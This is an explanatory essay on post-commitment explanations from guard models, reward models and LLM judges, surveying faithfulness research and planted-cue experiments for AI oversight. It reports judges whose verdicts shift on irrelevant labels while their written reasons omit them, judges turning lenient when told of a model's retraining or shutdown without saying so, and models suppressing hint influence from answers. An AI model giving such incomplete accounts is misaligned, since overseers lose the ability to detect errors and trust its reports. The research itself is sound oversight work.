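# Verdict first, reasons later: what explanations given after a decision can tell overseers

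## Systems that give a verdict before their reasons

A post-commitment explanation is a set of reasons that a person or machine gives for a judgment after settling on it. Such explanations are now common because AI companies use software to make many judgments. Programs check whether a message breaks a safety policy, score a chatbot's answers during its training, and pick the better of two texts. The verdict is the judgment itself (a label, score or choice), and the overseer is the person or program that reads the verdict and its reasons to catch mistakes. It matters to the overseer whether the reasons shaped the verdict or came after it, and the layout of the output doesn't reliably show which.

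### Four kinds of system

A guard model reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer and labels it as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy. The usual format goes back to Meta's Llama Guard. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" first, each as a single token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes). After "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line and then stops. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the same layout for Llama Guard 4, which might write "unsafe" and, below it, "S1,S2", the codes for violent and non-violent crimes. Qwen3Guard, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also names a category without giving reasons, but it has a third label, "controversial", for content on which policies differ. A category code is at most a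 partial reason, because it identifies the rule but not the words that broke it. Some guards also explain their labels. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one to write the label, then the categories, then a critique that explains both.

A reward model scores or ranks answers to supply the training signal for another model. The simplest kind is scalar, meaning it outputs one number per answer. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used one called QRM-Gemma-2-27B to score six answers to each of 650 questions. A scalar score doesn't show whether it reflects an answer's accuracy, politeness or length. Generative reward models also write reasons and, like any other system that writes, can give them before or after the verdict.

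An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Developers use LLM judges to run benchmarks, to choose among candidate answers and, as Feng and colleagues note, to stand in for reward models. The prompt sets the format of the judge's output, including the order of its parts. To produce training data for ThinkGuard, Wen and colleagues told a large model that it was "an LLM Judge" and asked for a safety assessment, a list of categories and an explanation, in that order. They could have put the explanation first and the assessment last with a small edit to the prompt.

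Human reviewers often work the same way, clicking on an option and then filling in a comment box. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provides a purer case, because its more than 6,000 crowd workers explained verdicts they had not reached themselves. Each worker received two sentences and a label for how they relate (the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither), highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and wrote an explanation.

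### Two orders of writing

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, including its own output, computes a probability for every possible next token, and adds one. It cannot change earlier tokens, and everything it writes afterwards depends on them.

Let x stand for the input, v for the verdict and r for the reasons. In verdict-first output the model draws the verdict from the input alone, and then the reasons from the input and the verdict together:

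p(v, r | x) = p(v | x) × p(r | x, v)

In reasons-first output it draws the reasons first, and the verdict then depends on them as well as on the input:

p(r, v | x) = p(r | x) × p(v | x, r)

In practice, a model prompted to give its verdict before its reasons follows a different joint distribution over the two than the same model prompted for the reverse order. Probability theory allows a single joint distribution to be factored in either order, but nothing in how the model works forces the distributions under the two prompts to agree.

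Suppose a model is judging two summaries of a news article about a bridge closing for repairs. Summary A is two sentences long and correct. Summary B is longer and mentions the cost and the detour, but gives the wrong month for the reopening. In the verdict-first order, the model assigns a probability of 0.35 to "A" and 0.65 to "B", and writes "B". It then has to continue a text that already names B as the better summary. It is likely to say, correctly, that B covers the cost and the detour while A leaves them out. It may also mention the wrong month, perhaps as a minor flaw, but this can't change the verdict it has already written.

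With the fields swapped, the model writes its comparison before its verdict. Suppose that in 40% of runs the comparison mentions the wrong month, and the model then answers "A" with probability 0.95. In the other 60%, the comparison focuses on coverage, and the model answers "A" with probability 0.05. Over many runs, A wins 41% of the time (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41). The written reasons can now affect the verdict, for better or worse, which they could not do when the verdict came first.

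Researchers often call the two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) traces these terms to Camburu and colleagues, whose models were called PredictAndExplain and ExplainThenPredict. In PredictAndExplain, a classifier chose the label for a pair of sentences, and a second component wrote an explanation with that label placed in front as the first word. In ExplainThenPredict, one network wrote an explanation of the pair, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone. This was feasible because the explanations in the dataset tend to reveal the label. A network given only the explanation identified the label 96.83% of the time.

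ExplainThenPredict thus had to base its verdict on the written reasons alone. A reasons-first LLM judge, however, still has both summaries in its input when it writes its verdict, so the verdict can draw on them directly, whatever the comparison contains.

### The order on the page and the order of commitment

Commitment is the point after which the verdict no longer changes, whatever the system writes next. In verdict-first output, commitment happens by the time the system writes the verdict token, and it can happen well before that. In reasons-first output, it can happen before the system writes the first word of its reasons.

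Reasoning models complicate the verdict-first case because they write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The guard model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), for example, takes a policy and a piece of content, works through how the policy applies, and then gives its conclusion. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and can require structured outputs, meaning answers with fixed fields. A developer can therefore put the verdict at the top of an answer that comes after a long stretch of reasoning. Anyone who reads only the answer sees the verdict and an explanation but misses the reasoning that led to the verdict. Overseers can miss the reasoning behind human verdicts in a similar way. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level researchers compare pairs of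 answers, and each comparison took an average of 7.3 minutes in the easier set and 10.4 in the harder one. If a comment box opens only after reviewers click their verdict, it doesn't directly record what they were thinking during those minutes.

Early commitment is harder to see in a reasons-first system. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) models a reasons-first guard as having an "implicit pre-reasoning verdict", the label it would give from the input alone, and then writing reasons to fit it. When Na resampled the reasons several times, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. The summary judge would fit this description if the probability of "A" stayed below one half even after a comparison that mentions the wrong month. Its reasons would then be post-commitment explanations even though they appear before the verdict.

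The way developers make training data may encourage this. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model the correct verdict for each training example and had it write the reasons. They kept the examples whose reasons applied the policy properly and led to the verdict. A guard can thus learn to give its reasons first from examples written with the verdict already known. Wang and colleagues also found guards that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the label simply follows from the reasoning.

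Still, some reasons-first guards change their verdicts as they write. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that learns when to reason, and compares its verdicts with and without reasoning during training. By the end of training, reasoning turned a wrong verdict into a right one for about 23% of policies, and at almost every training step it corrected more verdicts than it made wrong. The two findings may be compatible. Na tested short labelling tasks and expected reasoning to be worthwhile where a policy has several steps or rules that combine, while AdaGuard handles policies supplied at run time instead of a fixed list of categories. An overseer would have to determine when each system settles on its verdict, and perhaps do so separately for each kind of input.

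### Why designers put the verdict first

Systems give a verdict before their reasons mostly to save time. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) timed two guards that screen images and text. The one that reasons first wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took about 10 seconds. The other, ResponseGuard, computes a probability in a single pass without writing anything, and took 68 milliseconds. For text, *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 milliseconds for a guard that writes out its reasons and about 57 milliseconds for one of the same size that keeps its intermediate steps in internal vectors. A chatbot's answer reaches the user piece by piece, and a guard that needs ten seconds cannot check each sentence as it appears.

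Writing out reasons also uses computing power on every message, and nearly all messages are harmless. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and sends only the content they flag to its reasoning guard. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

Several designs try to keep some of the benefit of written reasons without generating them for every verdict. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains its guard on written reasons, but the finished guard outputs only labels. ThinkGuard puts its critique last so that a user in a hurry can stop at the label. Na suggests attaching an explanation only when an audit requires one. Neither of Na's guards can write text, so a different model would have to explain the guard's verdict, perhaps weeks later.

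Verdict-first systems also give developers a probability they can use. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains how to take the probability of the first token as the score for "unsafe" and then set a threshold. With the same guard, a homework app for children might block at 0.2 and a tool for crime novelists at 0.8. In the bridge example, the verdict-first judge puts 0.65 on B, which a developer can treat as a close call and pass to a person. The reasons-first judge ends at 0.95 for one summary or the other, because by then the number mostly reflects how well the label fits the reasons just written. Its uncertainty now lies in which reasons it writes, and repeated runs are needed to detect it. Na found that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were zero or one, and Siegel and colleagues likewise saw higher confidence in models that explain first.

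A first-token probability also needs checking, because a probability of 0.65 may well not mean that the verdict is right 65% of the time. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a single verdict token makes guards overconfident and lets them rely on telltale phrases. They measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own guard, which scores the whole text under each label.

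### Plausible reasons, faithful reasons and what an overseer wants from them

An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the verdict. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) define both terms similarly in *From Plausible to Actionable*, and call language models' explanations of their own outputs "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

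Suppose the summary judge picks B because B is longer, and would pick almost any longer summary. The explanation "B covers the cost and the detour" is plausible, and a reader who checks the article will find that it is true. But it is unfaithful, because the judge would have picked B even if the extra sentences had been padding. The explanation "B is longer" would be faithful, but it would persuade hardly anyone that B is the better summary.

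Rationalization means giving plausible reasons that did not produce the verdict. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a model's general ability to justify decisions, but overseers have to worry about rationalization in the narrow sense. Rationalizing in this sense does not imply an intent to deceive. A model that has written "B is better because" adds a clause that fits, as it would to complete any other sentence.

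Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give a wrong verdict and still explain faithfully how it reached that verdict, which would be close to ideal for an overseer. Siegel and colleagues observe that only reasons written before a verdict can have caused it, but reasons written afterwards may still describe the cause correctly.

How much this matters depends on what the overseer is trying to do. An overseer who wants to spot a wrong verdict needs to find out that B has the wrong month, and any explanation that leads to that discovery is useful, even an unfaithful one. An overseer who wants to learn the system's rule and predict its verdicts on the next thousand pairs learns more from "B is longer" than from any number of true remarks about detours. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations do help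 with this kind of prediction. An overseer may also want to correct the verdict. In verdict-first output, the correction has to come from outside because the verdict came before the reasons, so a person changes the label or sends the verdict and its reasons back to the model for another pass. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving another. For example, one that exposes a bias towards length gives a developer good grounds to retrain the judge, but doesn't establish whether B was the worse summary of this article.

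## What a reason given afterwards can show in principle

Reasons written after a verdict cannot have caused it, but they may still carry information about how the system reached the verdict or whether the verdict is right.

### Cause and information

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that researchers had both called faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the written reasons, so an explanation given after the model has committed to a decision can have only explanatory faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness score as a function of the input, answer, explanation and model, but not of the order in which the model wrote the answer and explanation.

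Explanations given after a verdict can be evidence of what decided it, even though they didn't affect it. A falling barometer can similarly warn of a storm without causing it, because low air pressure leads to both. A verdict and its explanation also share a source, since both come from the same model reading the same input. Suppose a model compares pairs of summaries and decides half of the pairs by length and half by accuracy. Its explanations mention length in 60% of the pairs it decided by length and in 10% of the pairs it decided by accuracy. When an explanation mentions length, an overseer can raise the probability that length decided the pair from 50% to 86% (0.30 / 0.35).

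Siegel and colleagues (2025) use this kind of statistical dependence as the criterion for an informative explanation, so what the explanation mentions should vary with what mattered to the decision. An explanation that copies out the whole input always includes the decisive detail, but the reader can't tell from it which detail that was, as Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

The strongest case against this view is in Sarkar (2024), *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. Sarkar argues that a model's explanation is just the output of another run of the model, written in the form of a justification. He calls it an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it is supposed to explain. His argument holds only if the model has no access to information about how it produced its output when it writes the explanation. That condition is doubtful in a transformer, the design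 behind most current language models. A transformer keeps internal vectors computed for earlier tokens and draws on them for each new one, so it may still have access to traces of the computation behind the verdict when it writes its reasons. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses them.

An explainer with no access to the decision process can still be right. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes explanations mainly by the explainer's access to that process instead of by when the explanation is given. It reserves "post-hoc rationalisation" for explanations from a source that has no more information than any other observer, and calls explanations "introspective" if they rest on the decision process itself. An observer who has watched a judge pick the longer summary 200 times in a row can say "because it's longer" and probably be correct, at least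 for summaries of that sort.

A single explanation still leaves much unknown about the rule a system follows. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from all the rules the system might be following, given what the overseer already knows about it. It keeps the rules that give the observed verdict on this input, then narrows these to the rules that would also yield the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step leaves a less complex set, where complexity means roughly how well the rules in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature of the input, is uninformative if the rule could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the developer can vouch that the function changes only gradually, or that the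 explanation also holds for nearby inputs.

These proofs cover numerical methods applied to tables of data, but written reasons have a similar problem. The reason "B is longer" is consistent with a judge that always prefers length and with one that prefers length only in local news. "I choose the longer of any two news summaries" is a stronger claim, which an overseer can test on other pairs.

### What it takes to reveal an error

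An overseer looking for wrong verdicts needs the reasons to change the odds. With x for the input, v for the verdict and r for the reasons, as before, the requirement is that

P(wrong | x, v, r) ≠ P(wrong | x, v)

for at least some of the reasons the system gives. These are the overseer's probabilities, based on as much of the input as she has managed to take in.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The overseer reads the reasons and flags the ones that look weak, which are 40% of the reasons given for wrong verdicts and 15% of the reasons given for right ones.

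| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right verdicts | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All verdicts | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |
| Share wrong | 23% | 7% | 10% |

If she rechecks the 175 flagged cases, she finds 40 errors, compared with 17 or 18 if she rechecked 175 cases at random. But the other 60 of the 100 errors are in cases whose reasons looked fine.

The gain comes entirely from her flagging 40% of the wrong verdicts but only 15% of the right ones. If the reasons look equally good in both groups and she flags 15% of each, 15 of her 150 flagged cases are wrong. That is an error rate of 10%, the same as before she read the reasons. A system that writes persuasive reasons for whatever verdict it has given will tend towards this result. It could even leave her worse off than if she had picked cases at random. If she flags 10% of the wrong verdicts and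 15% of the right ones, only 7% of her flagged cases are wrong.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reader would gain nothing from any of these explanations. This reader has the full input and the verdict, knows how both relate statistically to the truth, and draws every inference that probability theory allows. An explanation computed from the input and the verdict adds no information, so for this reader the two probabilities above are always equal. The 23% in the table therefore depends on the overseer having missed something. Perhaps she skimmed the article about the bridge, and the judge's remark about the reopening date led her to reread it.

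The theorem also limits how much explanations can add. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The score is 1 if the biopsy finds disease, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the physician doesn't order one. Perfect use of the patient's data would raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over the best the physician could do without the data. Each of the four kinds of explanation they tried could add far less than that on its own, so the physician would still have to go back to the X-ray to get the full gain.

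Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give an extreme example of an explanation that is useful but unfaithful. Their imagined system explains its outputs by highlighting random content words in the text when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation indicates a wrong answer. Yet every highlight is false as a claim about what the system relied on. Improved performance by users shows only that the explanations look more convincing when the system is right.

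### A bad rule honestly reported, a good argument after the fact

Suppose a guard blocks every message containing the word "kill" and nothing else. Someone asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, and the guard writes "unsafe" and explains that the message contains "kill". The explanation accurately describes the guard's rule but is a poor justification for the label. That lets the overseer notice the mistake and expect the same one with questions about killing weeds.

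Another message reads "I'm going to kill him tonight, where does he park?" The guard blocks it and gives the reason that the writer is threatening someone and wants to know where to find him. The overseer can check this reason against the message in seconds, and it is a sound argument for a correct verdict. But it gives her no information about how the guard works. If she treats it as a description of the guard, she will expect the guard to block "He won't wake up tomorrow, where does he park?", which it lets through.

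Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for decisions about single cases, only checkable arguments help, and that whether an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning is "largely irrelevant". In their model case, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze and highlights a path, which a person can trace far faster than they could solve the maze. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging the system or predicting how well it will perform on new inputs. They also think that most tasks don't allow such a quick check.

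Some verdicts are also easier to confirm from a reason than their opposites. In moderation, one quoted sentence can show that a message breaks a rule, but no quotation can show that a long message is harmless. A bad reason doesn't prove the verdict wrong, just as a highlighted path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. The verdict may be right for some other reason, so a weak reason justifies only a second look at the case.

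### How much credit plausible reasons earn

A good argument becomes dangerous when a reader takes it for an account of how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. The judge cannot detect the problem by reading carefully, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether the explanation matched the model would already have to understand the model, and would not need the explanation.

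So faithfulness needs a different kind of test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions, often unstated. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model decides similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. All three are open to doubt. For example, two guards might agree on every message in a company's logs while one matches keywords and the other responds to the writer's intent.

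Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that strict faithfulness is the wrong target. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always disagree with the model on some input, and researchers can go on refuting one method after another without learning which are good enough to use. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This approach suits the judge that mentions length in 60% of one group and 10% of the other, whose explanations are worth reading even though they fail the strict standard.

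Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, is more sceptical. The paper is about language models that explain human decisions, such as choices between gambles, rather than their own verdicts, but much of the argument carries over. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A model that predicts people's gambles and plausibly attributes them to fear of losses deserves credit for the predictions and the rationales. It does not yet deserve credit for explanation, because it could have produced both by picking up surface patterns and adding some textbook psychology.

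In Wang's view, before researchers can count an account as an explanation, they must say what it is supposed to track, such as sensitivity to losses. They must also show that a system that merely rationalizes would fail the same test, and use evidence suited to the target, such as gambles on which fear of losses and a general dislike of risk predict different choices. Their claim should cover only the tasks and people they tested.

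One of the rivals on Wang's list is a system that receives the decision and then writes reasons for it. A verdict-first judge also fits this description once it has written its verdict. A simple control would be to give a second model the message and the label "unsafe", and ask it for reasons. If those reasons are as convincing as the guard's own, then the guard's reasons could be convincing without describing how it decided, and their persuasiveness is no evidence that they do. Changing the word "kill" in the message and checking whether the label changes would reveal more, and later tests of explanatory faithfulness use a similar method.

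Wang's standard seems right for claims about how a system works, and models could meet it one day. It matters less for the overseer with 175 flagged cases, because she claims only that cases with weak reasons are wrong more often, not that the reasons explain anything. She can confirm her claim by counting the errors.

### The defence of human rationalization

Wang considers the objection that people's accounts of their own decisions are no better, and answers that this is why psychologists treat such accounts as data to be checked. In experiments, people have given reasons for choices they never made. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) nevertheless defends rationalization, which it defines as concocting, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and often then adopting them. Cushman thinks this is useful because instincts, habits and social norms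 contain information that the person has never put into words. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake, without knowing that snakes can be venomous, may explain it afterwards by deciding that snakes are dangerous. The belief played no part in the recoil, but it is true, and she can now plan around it. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction".

If he is right, an unfaithful reason can contain true information about the world. A guard might react correctly to a new kind of scam that no policy describes, and the reasons it then makes up to fit the label might show what is wrong with the message. De Neys, one of the more sympathetic respondents, cites experiments in which people solve a trick arithmetic problem correctly at once but can justify the answer only after time to think.

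Other respondents doubted that this happens much. Dahl and Waltzer note that in one of Cushman's main examples, people who were tricked into thinking they had chosen a holiday destination raised their rating of it by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Stafford's reply is titled *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. Altay and Mercier (2020) accept that rationalization is an adaptation but think its function is to protect a person's reputation. They find no good evidence that it improves decisions.

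Ellis and Schwitzgebel raise the objection that matters most to an overseer, which is that refuting the reasons someone gives for a decision may not change it if the real reason is something else. In their example, a newsagent gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1, and she keeps it, telling herself that he is careless and once sold her a damp newspaper. If a friend talks her out of these reasons, she will find others, because her real motive is the money, which she never mentions. The keyword guard would behave similarly. Even if an overseer established that the man in the parking message is a video game character, the guard would still block the message because it contains "kill". Weinberg and Weinberg add that knowing the real basis of a decision makes errors easier to notice. For example, a worker who saves too little because she is copying older colleagues might realize that their pensions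 are better than hers if she knew she was copying them.

In his response, Cushman accepts a distinction between self-serving rationalization, which makes what someone has done look good, and self-benefitting rationalization, which extracts something true from it. The second kind works only insofar as the process behind the action is good, and he thinks instincts and norms generally are. A guard that is right 900 times in 1,000 may meet that condition on average, and reasoning backwards from its labels would then often reveal something true about the messages. In the other 100 cases, which are the ones the overseer is trying to find, the same procedure produces a justification for a wrong label.

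## Experiments with planted cues in LLM judges

An overseer usually has no independent record of what led a judge to pick one answer over another, so she cannot check the judge's stated reasons against it. Researchers get around this by adding a possible cause themselves, a detail irrelevant to quality called a cue, and checking whether the verdict changes. If it changes and the stated reasons don't mention the cue, those reasons are incomplete, because the cue affected the verdict.

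The method comes from work on models that answer questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers and found that the models justified those answers in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put a hint at the answer into the prompt, and the models often followed the hint but seldom mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that earlier work found rates of mention as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Those models wrote their reasoning before their answers. Researchers have since tried the method on LLM judges, including some that give their reasons only after the verdict.

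### How the test works

The experimenter gives the judge a question and two answers, followed by two short sentences saying that answer 1 dates from 2025 and answer 2 from 1950. After the judge gives its verdict and reasons, she swaps the dates and runs it again, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the order of the answers. If the judge picks answer 1 the first time and answer 2 the second, the dates made the difference. To limit random variation, she can set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes it write the most probable token at every step.

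*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) defines two measures for this test. The Verdict Shift Rate is the share of pairs whose verdict flips when the labels are swapped. The Cue Acknowledgment Rate is the share of written reasons that explicitly mention the cue as a reason for the verdict. The invented results below cover ten pairs of answers, each judged twice, giving 20 written reasons.

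| Number of pairs | Verdict when answer 1 is "new" | Verdict when answer 1 is "old" | Reasons that mention a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Answer 1 | Answer 1 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | Answer 2 | Answer 2 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | 1 of 6 |
| 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 1 | 0 of 2 |

Four of the ten verdicts flip, so the Verdict Shift Rate is 40%. Two of the 20 reasons mention a date, so the Cue Acknowledgment Rate is 10%.

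Marioriyad and colleagues calculate their published figures slightly differently. They take the rate at which the judge picks answer 1 when that answer has the favoured label and subtract the rate when it has the other label. In the table, that is 70% minus 50%, or 20 points, because the one pair that moved towards the "old" answer cancels one of the three that moved towards the "new" answer. A published shift of 20 points therefore means that at least 20 verdicts in 100 flipped, and possibly many more.

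The acknowledgment rate covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. An overseer would rather know how often the reasons mention the label when it did change the verdict, which in the table is one time in eight. If the overall rate is zero, this rate is zero too.

### Two studies of verdict-first judges

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 pairs of answers from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and LitBench contains short stories written to a prompt. The labels planted on the answers gave either a date (2025 or 1950) or a source (a human, a human expert, a large language model or unknown).

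Dates had the largest effect on the factual questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it had the newer date and in 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. The shift for Gemini was 16 points. On the stories, the same labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. The swap is necessary because GPT-4o picked the first story 61% of the time even when it was labelled as the old one, so a single run with the "new" label in first place would have greatly exaggerated the effect of the date.

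Both judges preferred answers labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", and "LLM" to "unknown". The largest of these effects was a 22-point shift in Gemini's verdicts on stories between "human" and "LLM". On factual questions, the expert label shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points compared with "unknown". Some of the smaller shifts may be noise. GPT-4o's preference for "human" over "LLM" on factual questions was 4 points, or a net four pairs in 100. If exactly four verdicts had flipped at random, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight.

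The judges gave about 3,400 reasons across all the runs, and none mentioned a label. Instead, the judges praised qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

These explanations were post-commitment, because the prompt asked for the number of the better response first, then a brief explanation, and nothing else. The paper sometimes calls them "chain of thought", even though they came after the verdict. Gemini-2.5-Flash can also reason before it starts its answer, and the paper doesn't say whether it did so here.

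Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and six kinds of label, adding the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They kept the same datasets, number of pairs and verdict-first format. GPT-4o's results for dates match the earlier ones exactly, so they may well come from the same runs and shouldn't count as a replication. The table gives the results on stories for three kinds of label, with the shift in percentage points followed by the acknowledgment rate in each cell.

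| Judge | Date (new or old) | Source (human or LLM) | Education (educated or uneducated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

When Claude-3-Haiku judged stories, its verdicts depended mostly on which story had the newer date, but none of its 200 explanations mentioned dates. An overseer reading them would have found no sign of the problem.

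The paper's title is too strong for the factual questions. Dates appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen's, and education appeared even more often (58% and 76%). The dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. Dates never appeared in the other four judges' reasons, and education appeared in at most 7% of them. Averaged over all judges and labels, shifts were larger on the stories than on the factual questions (23 points against 18), and mentions were rarer (2% against 10%). Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended.

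The author's ethnicity appeared in 25% of Gemma's reasons on factual questions and 46% of Qwen's, but swapping the ethnicity labels produced net shifts of zero and 3 points, respectively. For these judges, a mention of the label was therefore poor evidence that it had affected the verdict.

Neither paper explains whether a person, a model or a keyword search decided what counted as a mention. This could affect the results, because "more up to date" might refer to the label or to the content of the answer. A strict scorer would miss some indirect references, though probably not enough to change the overall result for Claude-3-Haiku.

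### Reasons written before the verdict

Both studies used verdict-first judges, but the omissions also occur when the reasoning comes first. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight judges label 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs they added a sentence to the prompt about the scores' consequences, such as the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model under evaluation. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of a set of borderline responses that a version of DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the added sentence said that high scores would put the evaluated model in front of millions of users.

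This judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of its reasoning texts for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes in general, and found no acknowledgment of the added sentence. A keyword search can miss an unusual paraphrase, but is unlikely to miss thousands.

Other reasoning models mention cues in their working but leave them out of the answer. Young gave hints to open-weight reasoning models and found, again by keyword, that about 87.5% of their working acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of their answers. He thinks the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss many of the cues. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026)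 use planted labels to compare judging protocols, including one that fixes the evidence before any preference.

### What an omission shows

When a planted cue shifts a judge's verdicts substantially and the judge doesn't acknowledge it, the stated reasons leave out a cause, but they may still be true. For example, a judge might find two answers almost equal and slightly prefer the clearer one, until a date reverses its preference. If it then praises the winner's completeness, completeness may also have influenced the verdict. The explanation misleads mainly by omitting the factor an overseer would most want to know about.

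The experiments also can't show how often ordinary verdicts have hidden causes. Marioriyad and colleagues put a conspicuous label into every prompt, but many real prompts have no such label. A company whose prompts never mention dates can't conclude from GPT-4o's 30-point shift that 30% of its own verdicts rest on something unstated. The real figure could be far lower. It could also be higher, because every answer has a length and a tone, which may influence a judge too.

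Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for hidden causes instead of choosing them in advance, which brought their tests closer to ordinary decisions. Their software uses a language model to propose features that might matter in a set of hiring, loan or university admission cases. It then tests whether each feature makes a statistically significant difference, and flags those that do but aren't cited as a justification in the written reasoning. Across seven models, it found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that nobody had been looking for, as well as known biases such as gender and race. So unstated causes do occur in realistic tasks, but an overseer can't tell from a list of them what share of verdicts they decided.

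The planted labels may also be relevant to which answer is better. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, and experts are more likely than strangers to be right about their field. A judge that can't fully check an answer has some reason to consider such labels, and it can't tell that the experimenter made them up. This is a fair defence of some of the shifts, at least on factual questions, but it doesn't excuse the omissions. If the date was a good reason to prefer an answer, the explanation should have included it.

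An explanation that mentions a cue can still be unfaithful, because the cue may not have affected the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested for this by asking models afterwards why they had given an answer, in 150 cases where the cue was the right explanation and 150 where it was not. Another model classified whether each explanation blamed the cue. Models without special training almost never named it. One of Anthropic's Opus models did best on exam questions with hints, but when the cue was the user's own opinion, it blamed that opinion every time. Its acknowledgment rate would have been 100%, but its explanations were no better than chance because they were wrong in every case that the opinion had not decided.

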